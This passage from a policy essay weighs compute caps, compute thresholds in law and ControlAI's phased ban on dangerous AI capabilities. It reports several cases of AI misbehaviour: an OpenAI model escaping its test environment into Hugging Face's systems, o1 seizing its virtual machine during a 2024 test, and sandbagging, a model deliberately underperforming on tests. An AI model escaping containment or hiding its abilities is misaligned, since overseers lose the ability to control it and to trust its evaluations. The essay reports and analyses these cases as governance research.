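| Ho and colleagues, prediction error | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, models with the best methods | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
| MIRI, weighted average across ability levels | 60-fold | 2 to 200 around its author's overall guess of 20 |
| Epoch AI, its author's best guess including later training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

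The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six, citing a 2024 study. Epoch AI's tenfold guess is the most useful number, because its author weighed the other estimates and tried to include training after the main run. He also says that his answer might change from day to day.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. That figure reflects cheaper chips and cheaper ways of running models as well as better training, so a regulator cannot use it to judge how quickly a cap on training FLOP becomes less effective. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the computation a dollar buys grows only about 1.3-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a study of prices that removed the effect of cheaper hardware and looked only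 at open models to limit the effect of competition. After these adjustments, the study found that prices fell about threefold a year.

### What a fixed cap allows after five years

If methods improve by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years a training run at a fixed cap can produce as much capability as a run with *g*^*t* times the compute could at the start. With threefold annual improvement, after five years a run of 10^24 FLOP would match a run of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the start, because 3^5 is 243. With tenfold annual improvement, it would match a run of 10^29 FLOP, a hundred times Aguirre's cap.

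| Years | 10^24 FLOP is worth, at threefold a year | Cap that would hold capability steady | 10^24 FLOP is worth, at tenfold a year | Cap that would hold capability steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 10^25 | 10^23 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 10^27 | 10^21 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 10^29 | 10^19 |

If methods improve from today's level at the slower rate, a legal training run would match the roughly 9 × 10^26 FLOP behind GPT-6 Astra in just over six years. At the faster rate, it would take just under three years.

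The coalition could lower the cap each year, but inspectors would soon be unable to enforce it. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, the cap would have to fall to 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP after five years. That is below the level at which the treaty requires any approval, and an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could complete a training run of that size in about three days. If the yearly gain were tenfold, a single H100 could reach the cap in under three hours.

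These calculations are illustrations more than forecasts. Epoch AI's range of two-fold to 50-fold a year compounds over five years to between 32-fold and about 300 million-fold. The calculations also assume that developers keep finding improvements at the same rate after the treaty stops them from training large models.

### Whether progress would continue without large experiments

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the compute used in the papers that introduced 36 techniques behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the techniques needed no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, and about half needed hardware no faster than eight H100s. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, used about 4 × 10^19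 FLOP. They would take about 42 minutes on 16 H100s at the speed Scher and colleagues assume.

These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests on larger models, so the research used more compute than Barnett counted. But researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully. In Barnett's data, the compute used for new techniques grows about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued to 2028, the median technique that needs substantial compute would take 10^24 FLOP, and a cap at that level might begin to slow research. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) concludes that some improvements do not depend on compute and that even the strictest hardware controls would not stop progress.

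The best evidence on the other side is that some methods help large models much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older and newer designs by training models at several sizes. It found that for models trained with about 10^16 FLOP, a decade of progress might have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20, or about 1.35-fold a year. Most of the much larger saving at modern scales came from the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and data. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the apparent gains would have been far smaller if compute had not grown.

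If that is right, a cap does slow algorithmic progress, because developers lose the extra gains that come with scale. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolated to 10^23. The experiments also did not test improvements in data, which may account for much of the recent progress. I expect gains under the treaty would be slower than tenfold a year, but nobody has measured progress under a cap, and even threefold gains each year would make this cap ineffective within a few years.

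The treaty counts only computation that adjusts a model's parameters, which leaves open a loophole that Aguirre's full tally closes: training a small model on a stronger one's output. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. OpenAI could have GPT-6 Astra write the data for a new model trained with just under 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors would see the data and could refuse approval, but MIRI expects the approved list to allow methods older than the treaty, and this is one of them.

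### The research ban

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty therefore prohibits the research as well as the large training runs. They worry about sudden advances in addition to steady progress. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years' progress at the threefold annual rate. They also worry that someone will find a different approach to AI that needs little compute. They argue that without the research ban, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which would be impractical and wrong.

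The ban covers training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers distributed training that could escape monitoring, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Governments would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing banned work. Work on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

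The compute cap thus depends on a ban on certain research, which is much harder to verify than a limit on FLOP. The treaty suggests interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, auditors inside high-risk organisations, and asylum for whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible methods, including search warrants and reviews of training code, but notes that some are not ready and others may be undesirable. It leaves open which research a treaty should prohibit.

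The treaty's list of approved training methods connects its compute cap to its research restrictions. Inspectors check the code of legal training runs above 10^22 FLOP, so anyone who secretly invents a better method cannot use it in such a run without an inspector seeing it. The research ban therefore doesn't have to catch every idea, as long as training a dangerous model takes more than 10^22 FLOP, since nobody checks runs below that threshold.

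### Objections to policing research

The most basic objection is that governments should not police ideas. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but say they see no other way to prevent superintelligence. They point to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private person produces it. American courts have never settled whether that violates freedom of speech, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it. They also cite US controls on cryptography, but this precedent is less encouraging because the government stopped using them that way in 1996.

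Academic freedom would suffer most directly, because universities teach and publish. The authors hope the ban will have little effect outside AI, though they accept that it may have to be broad within the field. They acknowledge that a government could abuse the power to track researchers, but argue that a private company with an obedient superintelligence would concentrate power far more. This argument will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but not those who consider it speculative and think the surveillance is certain.

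The scope is also vague. The draft forbids work that would "significantly increase" general capabilities or "dramatically reduce" the compute they take, and people will disagree about what meets either description. FlashAttention, one of the techniques in Barnett's study, performs the same calculations as older software but more efficiently. It would help both a hospital's diagnostic model and work toward superintelligence. Under the treaty, a research division would decide whether to ban such work or only monitor it, and would answer researchers' questions about the boundary. The US nuclear security agency does something similar for weapons secrets. Researchers would get a ruling when they asked, but they probably couldn't predict the next one with much confidence.

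A government could also run a secret programme. The authors estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical, so rival intelligence agencies might notice if many of them disappeared into classified work. They concede that a few people exploring a new approach on ordinary hardware would be much harder to find. Barnett adds in *The Closing Window* that a government may refuse to open its classified research to inspectors even if it has nothing to hide, and its rivals would then be unable to tell whether it was hiding anything.

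AI systems that can do AI research would further undermine the ban, because inspectors could no longer judge how much research was going on by counting human researchers. The treaty lets people keep running existing models, on the assumption that the models of August 2025 were not capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer. Models such as GPT-6 Astra are far more capable. Barnett says that once a model can substantially speed up AI research, governments have to monitor its use as well as the training of new models, and that this monitoring would have to cover clusters of only a few chips. He thinks that may be prohibitively difficult. Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because a developer has no known way to prove to a rival that no copies remain.

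## Compute thresholds already written into law

No government has yet capped the compute of an AI model, but several impose duties on developers whose models exceed a threshold in FLOP. The duties are mild: developers have to notify a regulator, test their models or publish safety plans. These rules are nevertheless the best evidence of how compute thresholds work once companies have to comply with them.

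| Rule | Line | Duties above the line | Who can change the number | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, manage its risks, report serious incidents, keep it secure | European Commission | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Report training plans, test results and safety measures | Secretary of Commerce | Revoked in January 2025 |
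| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents; the largest companies also publish a safety framework | State legislature | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | State legislature | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |

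### What each number triggers

In the EU, the legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to meet this test, but its developer can contest the presumption. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) place the burden of proof on the developer, whose duties continue while the Commission decides. The developer cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission still counts a risk that needs safeguards as a risk.

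The Commission also says that the level of ability that counts as "high-impact" rises as the best models improve. That suits a law meant to monitor the leading developers, but it would not suit a cap, because a dangerous model remains dangerous after somebody builds a stronger one.

A lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps determine which models count as general-purpose and so carry lighter duties, such as documentation. The Commission also considers what the model does, so one that only transcribes speech or plays chess does not count as general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP.

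The Commission had no power to fine anyone for the first year of these duties, until August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after the power to fine began, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. 张颖 (2026) writes in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* that the requests went to more than 30 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

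President Biden signed the American executive order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on taking office in January 2025. The order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, since a dangerous biology model may need little compute. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the Secretary of Commerce could update the thresholds without going to Congress. The first released model that Epoch AI puts above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3, came out in February 2025, the month after the order was revoked.

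California and New York kept the 10^26 figure. California's SB 53 applies its strictest requirements only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Only the legislature can change the compute threshold, but California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year from 2027.

### How many models cross the lines

| Line | Early count | Count by mid-2025 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
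| 10^23 FLOP | 2 in 2017 | At least 324 | None given |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1 in March 2023 (GPT-4) | 33, and possibly 22 more | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1 in February 2025 (Grok-3) | 2 | About 30 by the start of 2027, over 200 by the start of 2030 |

The count of 33 models above the 10^25 threshold comes from Epoch AI's list of large models, and the forecast for that count comes from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. The list stops in mid-2025, so the current number is at least 33. Bertuzzi (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, April 2026) expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

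The forecast for 10^26 is from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It assumes the largest training run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, and projects 10 models above the threshold at the start of 2027 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one. It counts only new training runs, so DeepSeek-R1 and the V3 model it came from count as one model. A regulator who counted every released variant would have far more models to process.

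The forecast may still turn out too high. Sam McCandlish has said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold at which duties begin under California's SB 53. Unless his figures leave out later training that the state counts, the law does not require a report on each of those models, even the ones that advanced the frontier. Anthropic has probably trained larger models too, and those would bring the company under the law.

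Outsiders can rarely check whether a model is above or below a compute threshold. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 compute estimates as high-precision. It inferred many of the others from benchmark scores, remarks about cost or the hardware a company was known to own. A regulator with access to a developer's records could estimate compute much more accurately, but it could not rely on journalists and rival companies to notice a false report.

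### Distillation

When a developer distils a large "teacher" model into a small "student", the Commission counts the compute used to generate private training data with the teacher, but not the compute used to train the teacher.

Suppose a student model with 20 billion active parameters trains on 30 trillion tokens, which takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. A teacher model with 100 billion active parameters generated 5 trillion of those tokens, which took another 10^24 FLOP. The student's total is 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU threshold, no matter how much compute was used to train the teacher.

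The Commission also counts the compute used to generate data that is later discarded. If the teacher wrote ten drafts of everything and the developer kept the best, the writing alone would take 10^25 FLOP and the student would be over the threshold. But the Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may not be able to tell it from other public text. The developer could therefore bring the total back down to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP by publishing the finished dataset. Few companies would give their rivals such a dataset to avoid some testing and paperwork, but they might well do so to avoid a ban.

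It makes sense for a reporting law to leave the teacher model's compute out of a distilled model's total, because otherwise every small model distilled from GPT-6 Astra would count as a systemic risk, however weak it was. New York's legislature tried a compromise in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million.

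### Further training

Developers can also improve a finished model by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research showing that many such improvements are worth as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, and some are worth more than a twentyfold increase.

When the original developer does this work, the Commission adds the compute to the model's total, even after release. California also counts retraining, as 张颖 notes. But both count only the compute used, not how much the model improved. If a developer uses an extra 1% of compute on a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the improvement is equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute, the official total rises to 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP while the model performs like one trained with 4.5 × 10^25.

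The law-journal article suggests a safety buffer, a lower threshold that allows for later improvements of fivefold to thirtyfold. To catch every model that could reach the level of a 10^26 FLOP run, a regulator would therefore have to set the threshold somewhere between 3.3 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a range so wide that a buffer can guarantee little.

### Splitting the work between companies

The EU's rules are looser when a different company does the further training. The Commission treats that company as responsible for the new model only if the further training uses more than a third as much compute as the original model's training. The Commission set the threshold as a proportion because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model.

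DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training run took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If that was the model's total training compute, an unrelated company could add 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning and produce a model trained with a total of 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP. Neither company would have to notify the Commission, because DeepSeek did not do the extra training and the other company used less than a third of the original model's compute.

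The proportion gives odd results for large models. Epoch AI estimates that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so another company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it, more than the EU threshold itself, without becoming responsible for the result. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would instead have used a fixed figure, treating a model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP as a new covered model.

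Several companies could also take turns adding compute. If three in a row each added 30%, the total would more than double. The Commission has some safeguards against this. Work that one company does on another's behalf counts towards the other's model, and when a consortium releases a model, its coordinator is usually responsible. The one-third figure is only indicative, and the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk regardless of how much compute it used. These safeguards depend on somebody noticing that the companies are working together, or that the model has become unusually capable.

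### More compute at the moment of use

None of these laws counts the compute a model uses to answer its users. The Commission counts inference only when the inference produces training data. Yet DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score on a mathematics contest tripled without further training when the model reasoned at length.

Users can get some of this benefit themselves by putting worked examples in a prompt, asking for step-by-step reasoning, or running the same question many times and keeping the best answer. A developer can therefore comply with a training threshold while its customers get abilities from the model that nobody saw in testing.

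The law-journal article also considers measuring the compute used for a single answer, but argues that this is probably impractical because developers rarely publish the data and researchers know less about how that compute affects ability. Heavy inference also makes it harder for outsiders to estimate training compute. Epoch AI would not infer the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their test scores, because the extra compute the models used when answering had raised those scores.

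### Models that never reach the market

The AI Act excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. 张颖 argues that this exclusion leaves it unclear whether the Act's duties cover the models behind the incidents of summer 2026, when an OpenAI model in internal testing got out of its test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

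The Commission's guidelines narrow the gap. They treat a model's life as starting with its main training run, and a developer who can foresee crossing 10^25 FLOP should notify the Commission before the run ends. A model also counts as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes essential to a service it sells. The law might still not cover a model that a company uses only for its own AI research, which is the most important case for anyone worried about self-improving AI.

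According to 张颖, developing a model is enough to trigger duties under an Illinois AI safety act, but the main disclosure duties in the state laws still begin when a company deploys a model. Regulators learn about internal models indirectly, through risk assessments of internal use and yearly outside audits.

### Compute as a first filter

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* defends compute thresholds as a cheap way to decide which models to examine. Thorough tests are expensive, and different testers can reach different conclusions about the same model. Developers can train a model to do well on a known safety test or badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Compute is easier to measure, and a high threshold also limits the rules to companies that can afford to comply. OpenAI says training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, so a threshold set at GPT-4's training compute exempts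 universities and small firms.

Compute is an imprecise measure of risk, but *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on laws that use stand-ins for their actual targets, gives a reason to tolerate this imprecision. A 55-mile-per-hour speed limit stops some safe driving and allows some dangerous driving, but drivers and police can apply it far more consistently than an instruction to drive safely.

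Critics reply that compute thresholds are becoming less connected to safety. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) argues that efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning undermine the EU threshold. It discusses qualitative criteria as an alternative, but also describes the Commission as under-resourced. That weakens the case for qualitative criteria, because a regulator with too few staff to examine every model needs a crude filter more than a well-staffed one does.

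A more serious problem is how quickly the threshold becomes outdated, because there are reasons to move it in either direction. Cheaper chips and larger budgets bring more models above it, which is a reason to raise it, while better algorithms make the models below it more capable, which is a reason to lower it. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision.

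The Commission can update the threshold without a new law. Article 51 of the Act (text on ai-act-law.eu) requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It planned to brief member states in September 2025 but, Bertuzzi reports, had not committed to an update by April 2026. Some scholars would avoid the problem by measuring "effective compute", which adjusts FLOP for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation, but there is no agreed way to calculate it.

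*The Governance Misspecification Problem* gives an example of a law that did not keep up with technology. In 1992 the US Congress wrote detailed rules for digital audio recorders, expecting people to copy music onto tape, and left computer hard drives out of its definition. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court found that the rules did not apply to the device and acknowledged that its reading would "effectively eviscerate" the law.

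For a reporting law, the argument for using a compute threshold as a filter seems right to me only if the regulator also checks models below the threshold. If a harmless model is above it, the developer has to run some tests and notify the European Commission. But the same duties apply to a dangerous model below it only if the Commission designates that model, which requires staff to look for such models.

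### What reporting laws reveal about a ban

The EU's experience shows that a regulator can write down how to count training compute, and can expect a developer to give a figure to two significant digits before the main run begins. An agency that set a cap could reuse most of those instructions. But Aguirre and MIRI both rely on an agency that adjusts its limits as algorithms improve, and the Commission's hesitation suggests that an agency may struggle to do this. A cap would be harder to lower than a reporting threshold, since every reduction would outlaw somebody's plans.

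These laws provide little evidence about evasion because they give companies little reason to evade them. A developer that crosses 10^25 FLOP in Europe has to do work that the largest companies mostly do already, whereas under a ban at the same threshold it would lose the model. Even perfect compliance with the AI Act would therefore be weak evidence that companies would obey a cap, or that inspectors would catch those that did not. One proposed US ban, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act introduced in September 2026, also uses a 10^25 FLOP threshold.

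A cap would put the same pressure on the counting rules. The Commission lets a developer's best estimate be off by up to 30% of the reported figure, so a company could report 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith and actually use almost 1.3 × 10^25. That error hardly matters when the consequence is a missed notification, but under a cap, companies would plan to use the extra 30%. They would also routinely use the exemptions for teacher models, published synthetic data and outside modifications to build forbidden models.

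States have exploited this kind of wording before. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit" around the Earth. The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, which let it avoid the American early-warning system. The missile complied with the treaty's wording, and the two countries did not agree to ban such missiles until 1979.

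## ControlAI's phased plan to prohibit defined capabilities

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, starts from what an AI system can do rather than how much compute it took. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, October 2024) sets out what governments would have to do if they accepted that AI could cause human extinction and wanted to prevent it for at least 20 years. The plan prohibits four kinds of AI system outright. It also requires some developers and data centres to get licences, and uses compute to determine which ones.

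The plan has three phases. In Phase 0, Safety, countries pass laws that should stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1, Stability, adds international institutions so that those laws survive rivalry between states. Phase 2, Flourishing, is the scientific work needed to build powerful AI that people can control.

Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, explained the plan's 20-year term in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He said a fixed term forced the authors to check whether their measures together would hold that long. He expected superintelligence within three to 15 years and thought governments would need much of two decades to build the institutions and the science. Other AI development would continue in the meantime.

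Under Phase 1, an international commission modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would track compute and check that each country enforces the rules. A joint laboratory called GUARD would do research too risky for private companies and share the results with member countries once it had proved them safe. The podcast's host asked whether a country like Nigeria could count on receiving the results, since many discoveries can do harm as well as good. Miotti replied that the laboratory might release some results only to member governments, through special channels. So a country that joined would give up some freedom to develop AI in return for benefits that others could withhold.

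Phase 2 depends on a reliable measure of intelligence, which nobody has developed yet. Miotti compares intelligence today with temperature before thermometers, when people could only put a hand in the water and describe the feeling. With a reliable measure, a regulator could work out how much intelligence is too much and set the legal limit some way below that. Until then, the Phase 0 prohibitions have to rely on definitions in words.

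### Superintelligence

A later ControlAI policy brief, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, says that AI systems "must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks". This rule would allow AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures better than any person can, because it does nothing else. It would prohibit a system that outperformed people across most intellectual work, even if that system had never done any harm.

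ControlAI has not kept to one definition of superintelligence. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, its guide to lobbying for these policies, describes superintelligence as more intelligent than all of humanity combined. That definition would allow a system that was better than any individual at everything but weaker than humanity as a whole, which the rule in the brief would prohibit. In the guide, ControlAI also asks countries to ban only the "deliberate" development of superintelligence, which might give a defence to a company that developed it by accident.

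It is unclear what a developer would have to show. Miotti's closest proposal is to give an AI system the same jobs as remote workers and compare the results. He prefers this to ordinary benchmarks, which mostly compare AIs with each other. However, a system that beat the remote workers would only be treated like one that had crossed a compute threshold, so its developer would need a licence. The comparison gives early warning but does not establish that a system is superintelligent.

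### AIs improving AIs

Miotti calls this ban necessary for the rest of the plan, because an AI that can improve itself, or build a better one, can get past any limits people placed on the original. His example of a violation is GPT-4 helping considerably to develop GPT-5. A company could still use AI to transcribe a meeting about GPT-5, and Nvidia could still use AI to design chips, although better chips make the next model cheaper to train.

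To comply, a company would need to set up procedures that prevent this kind of work and to teach its staff that the work is dangerous. Inspectors could check both without testing a model. In that respect, the rule restricts developers' conduct more than their systems' capabilities.

ControlAI tried to keep the ban narrow by coining the term "found systems" for models whose parameters are found by mathematical optimisation during training. Programmers write ordinary software line by line. The ban applies when one found system improves another, so people may still improve AI, and handwritten code may still optimise other handwritten code.

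This did not satisfy one commenter in the forum discussion of *A Narrow Path*, who wanted to drop the ban on AIs improving AIs and keep the other three, arguing that a strict ban would be too unpopular and a weak one useless. The authors replied that their definition limited the ban to "a very small subset of all AI activities". The response was that the rule was still onerous because nearly all useful AI today, including ChatGPT, is a found system.

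Both sides have a point. The definition covers nearly every modern AI model, but the ban applies only to using those models to improve AI, so it would not stop a hospital from drafting letters with ChatGPT.

The prohibition would place a heavy burden on AI developers. Miotti said in 2024 that OpenAI and Anthropic were already using their models to speed up their own engineers. Leahy and Alfour write in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, an essay for ControlAI, that by 2026 people used AI for most software development tasks. A strict ban would now make the leading companies change how they write almost all their code. A looser ban would require a regulator to decide how much help is "considerable". Miotti accepts that this is a matter of degree and would leave it to the courts.

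Read literally, the ban also covers a large model that writes training data for a smaller one. That would close the distillation loophole in both the EU's rules and MIRI's draft treaty, but it would outlaw a routine technique. ControlAI's later brief is broader and says AI systems should not improve other AI systems, "particularly those not directly written by humans". The word "particularly" makes found systems the main target instead of the only one, so the brief's ban may also cover the handwritten code that Miotti wanted to exempt.

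### Breakout

Under the brief, an AI system must not be able to escape its designated environment. The regulator could also forbid developer-authorised access to outside systems if it judged that access too broad to be safe. An assistant that reads its user's email with permission would presumably be legal, but not if it used the same access to rent itself more computing power.

Miotti's example comes from OpenAI's tests of its o1 model in 2024. The testers gave o1 a broken computer security challenge that could not be solved as intended. The model gained control of the virtual machine it was running on, started a new environment and solved the challenge there. It never left the server, and Miotti acknowledges that people dispute whether this was a breakout. He wants outside inspectors, rather than the company, to settle such questions. The 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model got into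 Hugging Face's systems would be much easier to judge.

The developer would have to show that it was not deliberately building such a system and that it had designed the environment to prevent escape. If it discovered the ability anyway, it would have to remove or constrain it. If it could do neither, Miotti says the system "shouldn't be around".

Whether a model can escape depends on its surroundings as well as on the model. The same model could be legal in a well-secured data centre and illegal on a badly configured server, so an inspector would have to examine both. A stolen copy of the model would not come with the data centre's security.

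### Unbounded AIs and safety cases

An unbounded AI is one whose developer cannot say in advance what it will and will not be able to do. Miotti wants AI developers to work this out beforehand, as engineers calculate how many cars a bridge can carry before anyone drives across it. ControlAI's brief would prohibit developing or deploying any system without a safety case, defined as a robust argument for why the AI won't use the capabilities of concern.

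A neural network that looks for cancer in medical images would pass. It was trained only on scans, produces only text, and cannot run code, so its developer can be confident that it will not hack anything. A general chatbot would fail if its developer found out what it could do only after training it. Miotti says that developers sometimes still discover new abilities in a model a year after testing it.

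He doesn't think general systems have to fail. A developer could rule out one danger at a time, for example by proving that a model's training data contained no chemistry and that the model had not learned the subject some other way. Better methods for examining a model's internals might provide other proofs. But he concedes that nobody has yet bounded a general system.

On that reading, this prohibition is the broadest of the four. Until the science improved, it would rule out every leading general-purpose model, including those far short of superintelligence. That is hard to reconcile with Miotti's assurance that AI would keep transforming work and education during the 20 years.

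The brief's wording can be read as setting an easier test, in which developers argue that a model *won't use* a dangerous ability. That argument could rest on filters and monitoring, whereas Miotti asks developers to show what the model *can't do*. A model that knows how to make a biological weapon but has a reliable filter might pass the easier test and would certainly fail Miotti's. If a regulator adopts Miotti's test, the plan is close to a moratorium on general AI, but under the easier test it is not very far from what careful companies already attempt.

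The timing is also unsettled. A safety case before development requires a forecast of the model's abilities, and Miotti himself says scaling laws cannot provide one. *The Direct Institutional Plan* would require proof before a company runs the system. Taken literally, this requirement would forbid the tests that provide most of the evidence.

### Where the plan uses compute

Miotti regards compute as the best available proxy for how capable an AI system will be. He would not rely on it alone, because better algorithms and longer reasoning also make models more capable. The plan therefore combines the four prohibitions with licences, two of which use compute thresholds given in the brief.

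| Licence | Who needs it | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers planning a run above 10^25 FLOP | A detailed plan for reducing risks, with procedures for shutting the system down |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres above 10^17 FLOP/s | Tracking of hardware and checks on customers' identities |
| Application | Developers who build on a licensed model | Continued compliance with the safety rules, with automatic approval if the model gains no significant ability |

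The training threshold is the same as the EU's, but a developer would need permission to cross it, while the EU only requires the developer to notify the regulator. The data centre threshold of 10^17 FLOP/s is low. About 100 H100s reach it, and they would need more than three years at full speed to perform 10^25 FLOP. A regulator would therefore know about sites much too small to train a frontier model alone, which would make it harder to split a large run between them.

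The application licence addresses a gap in the EU's rules, which let a company add a great deal of training to somebody else's model without becoming responsible for the result. ControlAI would look at how much more capable the model became rather than how much FLOP the second company used. Capability gain is a better measure of danger, but somebody has to test the modified model to find out whether it qualifies for automatic approval.

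The prohibitions also apply below the thresholds. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training run would fall just short of needing a licence, but the model would still be illegal if it could break out of its environment. The regulator could delete the model and prosecute the developer, but would first have to discover the problem, and a developer that needs no licence doesn't have to submit plans. The comparison with remote workers should catch small models that have become unusually capable, but only if somebody tests them.

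The plan also includes a true compute cap. Miotti says it would limit the total computing power of any one data centre, so that anyone who broke the rules would need years to train a much larger model. He takes the idea from nuclear arms control, where inspectors estimate how quickly a country could build a bomb. Better algorithms shorten the time a violator would need. If a forbidden run would take ten years at the largest legal site, a tenfold gain in efficiency would cut that to one year, and Epoch AI's best guess is that such a gain takes about a year.

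The plan requires cloud providers to be able to shut down a customer's AI system in an emergency. A forum commenter pointed out that a provider might hesitate because a shutdown would be expensive, and suggested giving the switch to the regulator. The commenter then noticed that the plan's proposed on-chip controls would eventually do this.

### Criticism of the plan in 2025

In June 2025 ControlAI and Apart Research, which runs short research competitions on AI safety, invited people to look for weaknesses in Phase 0. Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* includes a summary of one entry, by Gideon Daniel Giftson T. He found vague definitions, capability bans that lacked "technical soundness", an unfair licensing system and too few reasons for countries to join. He recommended overseeing chips from the factory onwards, and a moratorium on general AI systems until there were adequate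 tools for analysing them.

The reviewer praised the entry for raising sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could. Sandbagging is a problem for every ban on abilities, since a hidden ability looks the same as a missing one. It matters less for a compute cap, because poor test performance does not conceal the chips used to train the model. Still, this was one entry in a short competition, and its summary asserts the weaknesses without demonstrating them.

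Another entry became an essay, *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, about how the plan might fail in China. Under the plan, national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making" could stop training runs, prosecute individuals, or dissolve a company and auction its assets. The essay argues that no Chinese regulator has that independence. In 2020, for example, China's securities regulator blocked the stock market launch of the finance company Ant Group at the last minute, after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised the country's financial regulation and alarmed the central authorities.

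Local officials are also an obstacle, because their careers depend on economic growth and a successful AI company brings growth and prestige. During an anti-pollution campaign that began in 2013, governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled air monitors to protect their industries. They stopped only when Beijing sent its own inspectors. A company could also evade the licences by training several models below the compute threshold and merging them later. The essay gives no evidence that merging would produce a much stronger model, so this seems less serious than the political obstacles.

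China might also leave the treaty once it could make its own advanced chips and had less to lose from sanctions. Other countries have left treaties when their interests changed. North Korea stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until it could develop nuclear weapons, and the US withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty when missile defence became a higher priority. The plan addresses defection by states only in Phase 1.

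The essay leaves open the possibility of an agreement with China, citing the country's civil nuclear industry, where regulators answer to the Communist Party but international inspectors can still check their work. It recommends seeking competent, transparent regulators rather than independent ones, and offering access to chips and shared research from the start. These objections also apply to a compute cap, since officials who would falsify a safety test could also falsify a register of chips. But outsiders have a better chance of catching a false register, because they can compare it with sales records and satellite images.

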